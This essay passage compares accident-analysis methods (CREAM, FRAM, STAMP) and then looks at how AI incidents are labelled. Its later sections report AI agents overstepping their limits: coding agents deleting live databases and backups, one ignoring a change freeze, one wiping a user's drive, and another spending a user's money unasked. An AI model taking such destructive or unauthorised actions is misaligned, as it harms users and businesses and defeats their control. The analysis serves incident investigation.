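Researchers could instead try to learn the links from accident data. Johnson and colleagues wrote a program that takes a table of which factors occurred in which accidents and looks for a network of links that would explain the pattern. They tested it on artificial data from a network they had made up, so they knew which links were true. With 200 cases, close to the size of MATA-D, the program found 72% of the true links, but only 52% of the links it proposed were true. Someone using it on actual accidents would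 not know which of the proposed links were false.

When Johnson and colleagues applied the program to the factors in the *Cidade de São Mateus* explosion, it produced a path from insufficient skills to design failure and from there to excessive demand. It is hard to see how a crew's lack of skill could have caused a flaw in the design of their vessel. Johnson and colleagues explain that "design failure" is an organisational factor here, not an event in the accident, and they expect users to interpret the network themselves. A simpler explanation is that badly run companies tend to have both insufficient skills and design failures. The program can also add links that appear both in Hollnagel's table and in one of its own networks. This may well produce a more plausible model, but the result can't count as independent support for Hollnagel's links.

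Another approach is to predict errors. *A Simulator Study of CREAM to Predict Cognitive Errors* (2003) describes a test at Halden in Norway. The researchers used CREAM to predict the most likely kind of error at several points in two difficult fault scenarios, and 15 different operators then went through each scenario in a simulator. People who knew little about the experiment classified the errors from video, eye-tracking records, the operators' spoken comments and an expert's commentary. Some predictions were right, but the results were less encouraging than those of an earlier Halden study. The researchers concluded that the technique needed more development before anyone could rely on it.

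This was a test of CREAM's forecasts, so it is only indirect evidence about the link tables. An antecedent can be a real cause in some cases without being common enough to predict anything. But the researchers had to make their predictions before they knew what the operators would do, which accident analysts never have to do.

### From a possible cause to the actual one

Even a well-documented link is only "possible rather than necessary" in any particular accident, as Fagerlind and colleagues put it. Even if good studies show that fatigue makes drivers miss signals, a tired driver might have missed a particular signal because a lorry was in the way. In the subway collision, for example, the operator's failure to react to the noise of the emergency brakes was stronger evidence of the cause than any general finding about night work.

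Busse (2002), in *Cognitive Error Analysis in Accident and Incident Investigation in Safety-Critical Domains*, found that error taxonomies based on psychological theory give investigators little help in classifying errors. Analysts seldom record how they weighed the evidence, so nobody can retrace their reasoning, and the result depends heavily on their expertise. Busse thought the resulting categories describe what happened and how more than they explain why.

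Analysts often consider several explanations before settling on one. Busse argued that investigators should keep the rejected ones because they can suggest further safety measures. She proposed setting out the rival explanations with a cognitive architecture, a general model of how the parts of the mind process information and pass it on. She tried this on ten years of incident reports from an intensive care unit in Edinburgh and on a new reporting scheme in a Glasgow unit for newborn babies. These case studies show that the approach can work in a hospital, but they did not measure whether it makes analysts agree more often. The approach also concentrates on the individual mind, and Busse left open how to fit it into an investigation of the wider workplace.

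CREAM partly answers this criticism, because the chain shows each step between the error and its cause. But it shows only the explanation the analyst chose. For the sleeping subway operator, a chain ending at his changed schedule and one ending at "temporary incapacitation" would look equally complete. If the analyst also recorded the rejected chain and the evidence against it, a second analyst could check the choice.

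Such notes would also make agreement tests more useful. Wallén Warner and Sandin found that their test could expose weaknesses in the scheme, in the coders' training and in how the accident information was presented. But a percentage of agreement doesn't show whether a coder misread a definition, which calls for a clearer definition, or overlooked a fact in the scenario, which calls for a better description of the crash.

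## Objections to cause chains and Hollnagel's own withdrawal

Some critics doubt that "error" is a useful thing to look for, or that naming the causes of an error explains it. They would object to a CREAM chain even if every analyst drew the same one and good studies supported every link. Hollnagel came to share much of this criticism, and in 2012 he declared his own method obsolete.

### What "error" refers to

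In 2001 Hollnagel and René Amalberti, a French safety researcher, objected that people use the word "error" for a cause ("the crash was due to human error"), an event ("selecting that mode was an error") or an outcome ("there is an error in the dose"). The human factors researcher Sidney Dekker makes a similar complaint in *Punishing People or Learning from Failure?* Like Massaiu, he adds that whether something counts as an error depends on the standard used to judge it. If a database mixes these meanings, its total number of errors doesn't count any one kind of thing.

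CREAM avoids most of this confusion because its error modes describe events and its causes don't include "human error". But Hollnagel sometimes confused events with outcomes, as when he classified the subway collision as "too far".

Hollnagel and Amalberti also objected that people judge errors in hindsight. Suppose a driver overtakes a lorry with little room to spare. If the oncoming car slows down, nobody records an error, but if it doesn't, the same manoeuvre is recorded as "too late" or "too slow". Analysts using CREAM can avoid this problem when a clear standard existed beforehand, such as the red signal in the subway case. The overtaking driver had no such standard, so the analyst has to judge the manoeuvre by its outcome.

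### Why an action made sense at the time

Written rules don't remove the problem either. Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, points out that an investigator who searches the manuals after an accident can nearly always find a rule that someone didn't follow. People also depart from the rules when nothing goes wrong, so the departure doesn't explain the accident. Dekker starts instead from the principle of local rationality, that people do what seems reasonable given their goals, knowledge, and limited time and attention. An investigator should therefore find out why an action made sense to the person who took it.

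One of Dekker's examples is an American Airlines flight that hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995. The official investigators traced a series of errors back to the crew's decision to accept a different runway and found evidence that the crew were hurrying. The flight was almost two hours late, the captain had asked to keep the speed up, and the first officer said they would have to "scramble to get down". Dekker objects that the investigators picked these fragments out of more than half an hour of flying. He argues that each had its own context, and that only someone who already knows how the flight ended would see "hurry" as the connection between them.

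The aircraft had also turned left, towards the mountains. Boeing later listed the instruments that would have shown this to the crew. Dekker replies that having the data in the cockpit doesn't explain why the pilots didn't notice it. They were busy with several tasks at once, and their goals determined where they looked.

A CREAM analyst could easily make the same mistakes by coding the hurry as "excessive demand" and the instruments as "observation missed". Most general consequents describe what was wrong with something, using words such as "faulty", "inadequate" and "insufficient". A chain can run from a missed observation to a faulty diagnosis to insufficient knowledge without recording what the crew were trying to do. The tables work better when a branch reaches an entry that describes the situation. In the late descent that Baxter coded, "competing task" shows that the pilots were doing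 other parts of their job, which makes their lapse understandable.

Dekker recommends reconstructing an accident in five steps. The investigator first describes the events in the language of the people who do the work, then divides a long sequence into episodes, establishes what the situation looked like during each one, and works out what the people wanted, what they were attending to and what they knew. The investigator redescribes the events in general psychological terms only in the last step, linking each term to the evidence so that others can check the reasoning and compare the accident with different ones.

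An analyst could use CREAM's categories for this last step. *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods* (Hollnagel and Speziali, 2008), a survey for Sweden's nuclear regulator, lists seven steps for CREAM. The analyst describes what happened, the working conditions and the timeline before choosing which actions to trace, which is close to how Dekker begins. But Baxter's coding of pilots' reports and the coding of major accidents for MATA-D both began with finished accounts, in which the pilots or the official investigators had already decided which facts mattered.

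### Whether a classification can explain

In *Punishing People or Learning from Failure?*, Dekker attacks error classification, although his targets are the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System and an airline scheme called Threat and Error Management, not CREAM. "Classification of errors is not analysis of errors", he writes. Saying that a pilot lost situation awareness means only that the pilot failed to notice something that later turned out to be important. Extending the analysis to supervisors doesn't help if the analyst then writes "failure to provide oversight", which judges the supervisors without explaining what they did.

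Dekker also complains that these schemes do little to explain how people's tools lead them into error. This criticism applies much less to CREAM, which has a category for technology and links it to particular actions. His complaint about supervisors applies to CREAM more strongly, since a branch can end at "management problem" with no explanation of why the manager acted that way.

Ljung Aust and colleagues reply that the method only organises explanations. If it could establish why accidents happen, they add, nobody would need to visit the scene or interview the drivers. This is a good answer to anyone who expects the tables to supply the explanation. It also concedes Dekker's main point, since the explanation has to come from the evidence and the investigator's understanding of it. A finished chain still looks like an explanation, so it is easy to forget how much of the work was done outside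 the method.

Hollnagel and Speziali raise a logical objection to root cause analysis, the search for a cause whose removal would prevent the accident from recurring. Removing one cause doesn't guarantee that the effect will stop, because something else may produce it. An airline could keep its pilots free of competing tasks before every descent, and they could still descend late because they miscalculated the distance. Anyone who assumes that a single CREAM chain shows everything needed to prevent an accident makes this mistake. The link tables make the mistake somewhat easier to avoid, because each row also lists the other antecedents that could lead to the same effect.

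### The disclaimer of 2012

In 2012 Hollnagel added a disclaimer to the CREAM page on his website. He wrote that people still seemed to be using and citing the method, but that he now considered it obsolete for three reasons. It focused on how actions fail instead of how performance varies, and on only one component of the system, the human. It also indirectly supported the concept of "error", although he added that it didn't really do so and that nobody seemed to have noticed.

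The complaint about failure applies most strongly to the link tables. All the error modes and most of the causes are ways of going wrong. Hollnagel had come to think that people constantly adjust what they do, and that these adjustments usually make things go right. A driver's habit of glancing in the mirror may prevent a crash on most days but one day cause her to miss a cyclist. The tables have a category for missing the cyclist but none for the useful habit. They list "performance variability" only as a possible cause of error.

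Hollnagel calls the study of what goes wrong Safety-I and the study of how work normally succeeds Safety-II. *The Emperor has no clothes* (Cooper, 2020) criticizes Safety-II, which it treats as another name for resilience engineering. An accident investigator has good reason to start from a failure, since the failure prompted the investigation. But Hollnagel is right that a collection of failures isn't enough, as the figures on irregular working hours at sea showed.

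Hollnagel's complaint about the human component is only partly right, because the tables also cover technology and organisation. But every search starts from something a person did. If an accident began with a failed pump that nobody had mishandled, the analyst would have nowhere to start. Letting the search begin at any entry, including "equipment failure", would solve much of this problem without changing any of the links.

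The complaint about "error" concerns the name, because analysts would look up the same causes in the same rows if Hollnagel had called the error modes "forms of action".

Hollnagel then went through the name word by word and decided that only "Analysis" and "Method" still made sense. He now thought it short-sighted to explain what people do by their cognitive processes. This criticism applies to the tables as well as the name, because observation, interpretation and planning are cognitive processes and each has its own group of causes. An analyst who fully accepted it would have to rebuild a large part of the person category.

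These objections don't address whether analysts agree or whether the links are true, the areas where the tests found the clearest weaknesses. Hollnagel also didn't cite an accident that CREAM had explained badly. His disclaimer reflects a change in his theory of accidents, so someone who doesn't share the new theory has less reason to abandon the method.

Many researchers kept using CREAM or its categories. Akhtar and Utne published their study of ships two years later, and Johnson and colleagues were still training programs on the categories in 2023. A thesis on road crashes, *Analysing road traffic crash causation from a systems-based perspective*, collects eight papers from 2008 to 2020, six of which use CREAM's road version. Opinion in the wider field has moved closer to Hollnagel's. Read and colleagues concluded in 2021 that research on human error had been useful but that the field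 now had to shift its focus from individual errors to the failure of whole systems.

### Functional resonance, applied to ValuJet 592

Hollnagel replaced CREAM with the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which he described in the disclaimer as what CREAM could have been if he had known more at the time. According to the *FRAM Handbook 2018 v4* (2018), an analyst can also use FRAM outside accident analysis, to study how people have done something, how they do it now or how they could do it.

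The basic unit of FRAM is a function, something that people or machines do, such as loading cargo. The analyst describes the functions an activity needs, how the output of each can vary, and the dependencies between them, called couplings. In physics, resonance occurs when small pushes timed to a swing build up into a large movement. In FRAM, ordinary variations in several functions can similarly combine to produce an outcome that none would have produced alone.

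Dekker describes one accident in enough detail to compare his account with a CREAM chain. The comparison below is a reconstruction, not a published analysis. In 1996 ValuJet flight 592 crashed after taking off from Miami, killing all 110 people on board. Oxygen generators in the forward cargo hold had caught fire. Employees of SabreTech, a maintenance contractor, had removed the generators from other aircraft, and the generators had gone into the hold without the required safety caps on their firing pins.

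Seventy-two workers had spent 910 hours over several weeks replacing generators. The work card required a shipping cap on any generator that had not been "expended", meaning used up. The generators they were removing had "expired", meaning passed their approved lifetime, but many had never fired. Many of the mechanics were Spanish speakers working from English instructions, and no shipping caps were available in Miami.

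With CREAM, the analyst would probably start from an omission, the missing caps. One branch would lead to "inadequate procedure", because of the wording on the card, and end there. Another might lead to "excessive demand", because the mechanics were under pressure. None of the 49 general consequents clearly covers a part that nobody has supplied, so the analyst would have to stretch "management problem" to include the lack of caps, or leave it out.

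With FRAM, the analyst would start by describing the work as it should have gone. Fitting the caps would be one function, and the analyst would describe its six aspects.

| Aspect | What it means | Fitting the shipping caps |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What the function starts from | A generator removed from an aircraft |
| Output | What it produces | A generator that is safe to transport |
| Precondition | What must be true beforehand | The mechanic knows whether the generator has fired |
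| Resource | What it needs | Caps and mechanics |
| Control | What guides it | The work card |
| Time | What limits its timing | The schedule for returning the aircraft |

The lack of caps now clearly fits as a missing resource. It also points to another function, supplying parts, which should have produced the caps as its output. The output of the capping function goes on to storage and then to cargo loading, and the analyst would do the same for each of these functions.

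The analyst would then compare the accident with everyday work. *Using a FRAM model for retrospective analysis (event analysis)* describes an accident as one "instantiation" of the model, a map of how the functions varied and affected one another on that occasion. For SabreTech, an important question would be what mechanics usually did when a part was out of stock. Perhaps they often finished the rest of the job and left the missing part for someone else to deal with, which normally caused no harm. On this occasion it coincided with a confusing card and someone's decision to send the generators by air.

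The CREAM chain suggests changing the work card, while the FRAM account also suggests adding a check between maintenance and cargo. The contractor could have held back every generator until somebody had confirmed that it was capped. A good CREAM analyst might well have thought of this, but the method's tables would not have led them to it.

FRAM also has drawbacks. It contains no list of causes, so Hollnagel and Speziali warn that its users need extensive experience of the industry and of human and organisational factors. Two analysts might divide the same work into different functions, which would make it hard to combine their results or count anything across many accidents. Since all work varies, an analyst will always find some variability and has to show that it affected the outcome. The analyst also needs to know how the work is done on ordinary days, which accident reports seldom describe.

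### Safety as a problem of control

Nancy Leveson, an American specialist in the safety of software and engineered systems, proposed another alternative, STAMP. It treats safety as keeping a system within limits, called constraints. As Hollnagel and Speziali summarise it, managers, operators and automatic devices each control some part of the system by giving instructions and receiving feedback. An accident happens when these controls fail to enforce a constraint, which can happen even if no component breaks.

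For ValuJet, one constraint would be that no live generator is shipped without a cap. The analyst would work out who was supposed to enforce it at each level, from the mechanics to the airline and its regulator, and whether they received the information they needed. The airline might have issued a correct instruction without any way of learning that the contractor couldn't follow it. CREAM could record this as a "communication failure", but STAMP also requires the analyst to specify what the communication was for.

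In 2008, Hollnagel and Speziali considered STAMP suitable only for experienced users and found that it took considerable effort. They grouped it with FRAM as a method that had moved beyond chains of events. By contrast, an article in an Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) bulletin lists STAMP with falling dominoes and slices of Swiss cheese as examples of ready-made accident models. According to the article, such models are usually linear and no longer adequate for modern process plants.

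### Choosing a method to fit the accident

Hollnagel and Speziali started with 21 methods, described nine in detail and sorted these by the kind of system each could handle, without trying to find the best one. They classified systems on two dimensions. One is coupling, which they took from the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984). A tightly coupled system has little slack, so trouble in one part spreads quickly to others. The other dimension is tractability, or how easy the system is to describe. Unlike a hospital emergency department, a post office is tractable, because people know how it works and it doesn't change much while someone is describing it.

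| | Tractable | Intractable |
|---|---|---|
| Loosely coupled | Root cause analysis and three other methods | None |
| Tightly coupled | CREAM, the Swiss cheese model, MTO | FRAM, STAMP |

The Swedish nuclear industry already used the MTO (man, technology, organisation) method. Hollnagel and Speziali called CREAM a borderline case, mainly for tractable systems but able in principle to deal with intractable ones. They found CREAM clearly described but not easy to use, and thought it was more reliable because it leaves a record of each step.

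A nuclear plant as a whole is tightly coupled and fairly intractable, so investigating a serious accident there would require FRAM or STAMP. But the regulator wrote in its preface that most of the incidents the industry investigates are simpler, and that CREAM and MTO suit them. It described these incidents as "less tightly coupled", which doesn't quite match the table, where CREAM is among the methods for tight coupling. It also gave no figures for how many incidents there were of each kind.

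The survey offers six questions for judging an accident. Three concern tractability: whether something similar had happened before, whether the organisation had procedures ready, and whether it quickly regained control. The other three concern coupling: whether the damage stayed within one subsystem, whether the consequences were familiar, and whether they were in proportion to the event that triggered them. A method for tractable systems seems reasonable for the New York subway, which had already had several collisions caused by operators' errors. On ValuJet 592, a missing cap contributed to 110 deaths, and that disproportion is a clear sign of tight coupling.

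Hollnagel and Speziali based these placements on argument and did not try the methods on the same accidents. Hollnagel had also invented two of the nine methods. Still, the survey is more useful for judging CREAM than the disclaimer is. In 2008 he and Speziali wrote that FRAM wasn't better than root cause analysis, only suited to different problems. They expected methods to become outdated as systems grew more complex. By that reasoning, CREAM could be obsolete for studying a whole power station but still adequate for studying why someone forgot to reopen a valve.

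### How the method shapes the findings

An investigator has to choose a method before knowing much about the accident, and the choice affects what they find. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) examined eight investigation manuals. All eight were based on the assumption that causes combine to produce accidents but still follow one another in a line. They generally covered factors to do with people, technology, organisations and information. Lundberg and colleagues concluded that investigators find causes that reflect such assumptions, and that each cause then typically becomes a specific problem to fix.

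They studied manuals, not how investigators used them, so this is only indirect evidence of an effect on findings. The comparison of analyses of the *Sewol* sinking is more direct evidence, because the causes overlapped much less when the analysts had used different methods. Cedergren and Petersen (2011), in *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations*, add that the choice of stop rule is arbitrary, which gives an investigator's assumptions more influence over which causes are emphasized.

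A CREAM analyst will find a human action at the start of every chain and few concrete failures by managers. A FRAM analyst will find variability, and a STAMP analyst will find inadequate control. Using a second method on an important accident would show which findings depend on the first.

Investigators also bring their own assumptions. *The context and habits of accident investigation practices*, a survey of 108 Swedish investigators in healthcare, transport, nuclear power and the rescue services, found that they differed in how far they saw the "human factor" as a dominant cause of accidents. Two investigators using the same tables may therefore expect different causes from the start.

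Even a complete and correct set of causes wouldn't determine what an organisation does next. For *What you find is not always what you fix*, Lundberg and colleagues (2010) interviewed 22 investigators about how they arrived at their recommendations, and reported that these depended on more than the causes of the accident. New York City Transit had to consider cost and the number of trains it could run when choosing among remedies for the subway's short stopping distances, and neither consideration appears in a chain of causes.

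## How AI incidents and agent failures are labelled

Most collections of AI failures label each incident with a sector, a type of harm and perhaps a technical cause, without stating how these are linked. Many of the newer entries concern AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as a browser, a command line or a database. Because an agent can delete a file or buy something, its failures look more like those of a pilot or a plant operator than a chatbot's wrong answers do. The schemes for labelling agent failures vary a good deal, and a few are fairly similar to CREAM's tables.

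### Three deletions

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of the company PocketOS, along with its backups, in about nine seconds. The agent was working on a routine task in a test environment. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it used an access token issued for managing web domains, which also allowed it to delete live data.

The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents lists this incident as *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Two other entries describe similar events. In *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), Anthropic's Claude ran infrastructure commands that removed a live database. In *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive* (2025), a user who was not a developer asked an agent to delete a folder and lost everything on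 the drive.

| Label | PocketOS | Website | Hard drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI principles | Safety; robustness and digital security | Safety; robustness and digital security | The same, plus accountability, transparency, and human autonomy |
| Industry | Real estate; IT infrastructure | IT infrastructure | IT infrastructure |
| Affected | Business; consumers | Business | Consumers |
| Harm | Economic or property; reputational | Economic or property; reputational | Economic or property |

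The accounts of these events suggest different remedies. PocketOS needed a token with narrower permissions, the website's founder needed someone to review the commands and check the backups, and the owner of the hard drive needed a confirmation prompt. A reader could not work out these remedies from the labels. The free text in the website entry mentions the missing review and backup checks, but a researcher who only counts labels will miss this.

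It is also unclear why the loss of the hard drive was labelled as a human autonomy issue and the loss of the PocketOS database was not, since both agents did more than anyone had asked.

### Where the labels come from

A language model chose these labels. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor uses a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and tags the events that involve AI. Language models then classify each event as an incident (it caused actual harm), a hazard (it could plausibly lead to harm) or unrelated. Another model writes the summary and the labels from three of the articles. The fields that the OECD lists by name include harm, severity, country and the people affected, but not the cause.

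The model labels each event when it enters the monitor, usually within days, so the labels can only reflect what reporters knew by then. By contrast, the NTSB published its findings on the New York subway collision the year after it happened.

The AI Incident Database has human editors and held 1,505 records in June 2026. Its *List of taxonomies* describes three sets of labels. One, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers harms and sectors. Another, from MIT, includes a "causal taxonomy" that records only whether a human or an AI was responsible, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it happened before or after release. All three deletions would presumably be labelled AI, unintentional and after release. The third set, called Goals, Methods and Failures, covers technical causes.

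Editors of the AI Incident Database work mainly from public reports, which often give little detail. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of accidents involving the same model of car. One car may brake unexpectedly on a motorway while another misreads a sign. The reports often contain no technical details that would distinguish such accidents, so the editors end up grouping them together. Finer categories would not help, because the editors would have no basis for choosing between them.

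Better access to the company would not fill every gap. Paeth and colleagues point out that the operator may not have kept adequate logs, or that customers may have modified the system. Establishing that the AI caused the harm requires knowing what would have happened without it, which they consider sometimes impossible.

#### A taxonomy that is not quite flat

Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, designed the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy so that each label helps the annotator choose the next. It is therefore unfair to call the taxonomy "flat". Suppose an online service has produced an insulting translation. The annotator first records the system's goal, translation, which is clear from the report. Earlier incidents in the database involving translation then suggest which technology the service probably used.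 The goal and the technology together suggest likely technical causes, such as unrepresentative training data.

The annotator also links each label to a passage in the report, explains the choice, and marks it as "known" or "potential". This addresses Busse's complaint that analysts seldom record how they weighed the evidence. In the first 41 incidents, 51% of the labels were only "potential", which shows how little information the reports contain.

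But these links connect similar incidents, not causes and effects within one incident. On average, each of the 41 incidents received nearly four technical causes, and the scheme does not record whether one led to another. The links may also encourage annotators to repeat earlier labels. If annotators give the first ten translation incidents the same cause, they will be inclined to choose it for the eleventh, which could inflate later counts of that cause.

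Coverage is another problem. By 2024, annotators had applied this taxonomy to 188 of the database's more than 750 incidents.

### Compulsory reports in the European Union

A company that runs an AI system can usually find out more about a failure than a journalist can, so compulsory reports could contain better evidence. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists several purposes of this duty, including alerting authorities early to harmful patterns and making clear who is accountable.

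To hold a provider accountable, an authority mainly needs to know whose system caused the harm. To find patterns, it needs descriptions of causes that it can compare across companies. If one provider attributes a deletion to "model error" and another attributes a nearly identical one to "excessive permissions", the authority may not notice the similarity.

In late 2026 the duty is not yet in force, so Article 73 does not yet oblige any provider to explain what caused an incident. In *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the Commission expected the rules to apply from August 2026. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to the systems covered by Annex I. General-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate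 reporting template.

### Sorting causes by who can fix them

*A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts the root causes of agent failures by who should repair them. (AgentOps is the survey's name for operating and maintaining agent systems.) System-centric causes, such as a failed database, go to the engineers who run the infrastructure. Model-centric causes, such as a hallucination, go to the machine-learning engineers, and orchestration-centric causes, such as a badly written prompt, go to the agent's developers.

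The survey also lists possible causes for each kind of failure. These are some of its entries:

| Failure | System-centric cause | Model-centric cause | Orchestration-centric cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | A database supplies outdated material | Hallucination or faulty logic | Ambiguous instructions |
| Planning | Unclear documentation for a tool | Failure to break down a complex task | Poor strategy for dividing the task |
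| Action | An outside service fails | Parameters in the wrong format | The agent's software misreads a tool's output |

This table is close to a CREAM link table because each row lists the possible causes of one effect. It could stop a team from blaming the model when the fault lies in the data or the prompt. But the search goes back only one step. "Ambiguous instructions" has no row of its own, so an analyst cannot look up why the instructions were ambiguous. In CREAM's terms, every cause in the table is a specific antecedent. The survey gives no figures for how often each cause leads to each failure.

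Sorting causes by owner identifies something people can change, which is the purpose of an investigation. However, all the owners are engineers. The survey classifies a vague user request as an orchestration-centric cause, which would assign it to developers who did not write the request. The scheme has no obvious place for a manager who gave an agent more access than it needed.

The survey also acknowledges that a failure in one part of the system often triggers a fault in another. Who should handle the failure then depends on how far back the analyst traces it. In the PocketOS case, an analyst who stopped at the agent's decision to delete would call the machine-learning engineers, while one who traced the failure back to the token would call whoever controlled access.

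Another taxonomy, MAST, covers systems in which several agents work together. *Why do multi-agent LLM systems fail?*, by Mert Cemri and colleagues, derives MAST's failure modes from execution traces, which show what the agents did. Wang, Li and colleagues cite this work on unclear task definitions, wrongly configured roles and agents that stop too early. Stopping too early is visible in a trace, and an unclear task definition is one possible reason for it. As with the taxonomies Hollnagel criticised in 1993, a list that includes both needs links to show which one explains the other.

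### Associations among 385 software faults

The closest thing to evidence for such links comes from bug reports. For *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) collected 13,602 bug reports and fixes from 40 popular open-source projects for building agents. They drew a random sample of 385 with the same proportions of frameworks, libraries, tools and applications, then developed 34 fault types, 12 symptom categories and 12 root-cause categories.

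The agent framework crewAI failed to install on Windows because it relied on a package that did not support Windows. The symptom was a dependency installation error, and the root cause was "dependency drift", meaning that the outside software a project relies on is no longer compatible with it. Hollnagel separates visible errors from their causes on the same principle.

The evidence for individual causes is unusually good because the researchers could examine the repairs that developers had accepted. If changing a line of code stops a crash, that line probably contributed to it, whereas accident investigators can seldom test a cause this way.

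#### The strongest rules

Shah and colleagues next looked for labels that tended to occur together. They measured the strength of a rule from X to Y by its confidence:

confidence = faults with both X and Y ÷ faults with X

The table gives their five strongest rules from a symptom to a root cause. The last two columns are calculated from their published counts. "Reverse" is the share of faults with that root cause that had the symptom. "Ratio" is the confidence divided by the overall share of faults with that root cause, so a ratio of 1 would mean that the symptom doesn't change how likely the root cause is.

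| Symptom | Root cause | Faults with both | Confidence | Reverse | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency installation error | Dependency drift | 26 | 93% | 33% | 4.2 |
| Build error | Dependency drift | 18 | 56% | 23% | 2.6 |
| Abnormal agent behaviour | State management complexity | 12 | 50% | 24% | 3.5 |
| Error in contacting the model | Model interface instability | 10 | 45% | 24% | 3.9 |
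| Unhandled exception | Error propagation failure | 19 | 42% | 66% | 5.3 |

(The ratios are approximate, because the published counts of root causes add up to 361 instead of 385.)

These rules help developers decide where to look first. A developer whose agent will not install should start with the dependencies, which caused 26 of 28 such failures. When an agent behaves oddly, a fault in how it tracks its state is a reasonable first guess, but that guess will be wrong half the time.

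#### Why an association is not a causal link

The rules do not show that one thing caused another, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. Confidence depends on which label comes first. The same 26 faults give a confidence of 93% when the rule runs from installation errors to dependency drift, and 33% when it runs the other way. The ranking of the rules also depends on the measure. The rule about unhandled exceptions has the lowest confidence of the five but the highest ratio, because error propagation failures are otherwise rare.

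Some rules nearly repeat a definition. Of the faults classified as "exception handling failure", 67% had the symptom "unhandled exceptions", and 77% of those classified as "UI rendering defect" had the symptom "user interface errors". These are the strongest rules from a fault type to a symptom, but a developer learns little more from them than from the fault's name. CREAM avoids this kind of repetition by having no causal group for execution.

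The coders may also have created some of the associations, because the same two researchers chose both the symptom and the root cause from the same bug report. If they believed that odd behaviour usually comes from badly managed state, they would have tended to pair those labels when a report was unclear. They worked through the faults in batches of 25 and settled disagreements by discussion, which doesn't measure how often they had agreed beforehand. When they independently judged which projects to include, a simpler task, their kappa was only 0.32 at first and rose to 0.83 after they revised the criteria.

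A causal claim would need a further test, such as introducing dependency drift into a working project and seeing which symptoms follow. The rules would be a sensible list of links to test.

#### Faults in the software, not in the agent's choices

The study covers defects in the software that agents run on. The largest group, with 155 faults, concerns infrastructure and reliability. Only 24 faults showed up as abnormal agent behaviour. The PocketOS deletion could have happened without any such bug, if the software correctly carried out a command the agent should never have given.

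Shah and colleagues also surveyed 145 developers, who rated the relevance of the fault types at an average of 3.97 out of 5. Most (84%) said the taxonomy covered the faults they had encountered. One objected that in many failures the model's output looks correct but is logically wrong. The ratings show that developers recognise the categories, but they are not evidence for the associations.

### What the user could still do

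Wang, Zhu and colleagues classify agent failures from the point of view of the people affected. They began with 3,754 records from the AI Incident Database and a similar collection, the AIAAIC repository. They searched these for agents, checked 950 candidates against the original news reports and kept 695. They also examined 280 of the records their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests the search missed about 230 in total. None of the 23 needed a new category.

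Each incident was assigned one or more of 12 failure modes, which cover problems during the interaction, after something has gone wrong, and over long use. Two coders independently classified 139 incidents. Their agreement on the failure modes was good for judgements based on news reports, with a kappa between 0.74 and 0.93.

Several of their examples are deletions. The four in this table each illustrate a different failure mode:

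| Incident | Failure mode | What the user could not do |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS database | No timely intervention | React within nine seconds |
| Replit agent deletes a company's database | Insufficient control | Make the agent obey a freeze on changes |
| OpenClaw agent deletes emails | Intervention or handoff failure | Stop the agent from a phone |
| Google Antigravity wipes a drive | No effective repair | Recover the files, which had bypassed the recycle bin |

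These categories separate events that look nearly identical in the OECD's monitor, and each suggests a safeguard to build. A delay before large deletions might have saved the PocketOS database, but it would not have helped the owner of the emails, who saw the deletions happening and could not stop them. The categories do not explain why any of the agents started deleting data, or how several failure modes in one incident affected each other.

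#### Autonomy as a condition

The study codes autonomy separately from the failure modes. An incident is low-autonomy if the user took part in each step, and high-autonomy if the agent took the lead and the user only delegated the task, approved proposals or observed the results. The autonomy level resembles CREAM's common performance conditions, which describe the circumstances of an action and don't count as errors.

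All 12 failure modes occurred at both levels of autonomy, but they took different forms. In a "boundary violation", for example, the agent does more than the user asked. At low autonomy, a student asked an image tool for a more professional headshot. The tool lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes, but she could discard the picture. At high autonomy, a journalist asked an agent to find cheap eggs, and it spent about $31 of the journalist's money on a dozen.

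High-autonomy incidents made up only about a third of the collection, but 54 of the 60 incidents with no timely intervention. Wang, Zhu and colleagues do not infer from this how often such failures happen, because the collection depends on what journalists reported. The high-autonomy incidents also tend to be more recent, so some differences may come from newer products.

The study's main conclusion is that what a user can see, stop and undo depends on how the agent is set up as well as on the model. This is plausible, but the incidents can't establish it because they involve different products doing different tasks. A proper test would give the same model the same task under different settings, as the study recommends for future evaluations.

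The study also identifies facts that neither source database records, including the agent's level of autonomy, the number of actions since a person last intervened, whether there was a checkpoint, and whether anyone could undo the result. A database could add these fields without adopting a linked scheme, and they would help an investigator more than another label for the type of harm.

### The case for flat labels

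Flat labels take little effort to assign. The OECD's monitor examines about 1,000 AI-related events a day, too many for people to trace the causes of each by hand. Popular AI systems can also repeat the same failure thousands of times, so analysing each case separately would be wasteful.

They also work when evidence is poor. If a report says only that an agent deleted a database, an editor can record the harm and the sector with some confidence, but someone who had to fill in a chain of causes would be tempted to guess. Even a detailed report may not trace the causes back very far. In one case from July 2026, described in the AI Incident Database's *AI agent system users*, an agent was cleaning up files on an investor's computer. A second agent, reviewing the work, reportedly misread a reference to the home directory and issued a command that deleted most of the files there. This account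 explains how the deletion happened, but not why the reviewing agent was able to delete anything.

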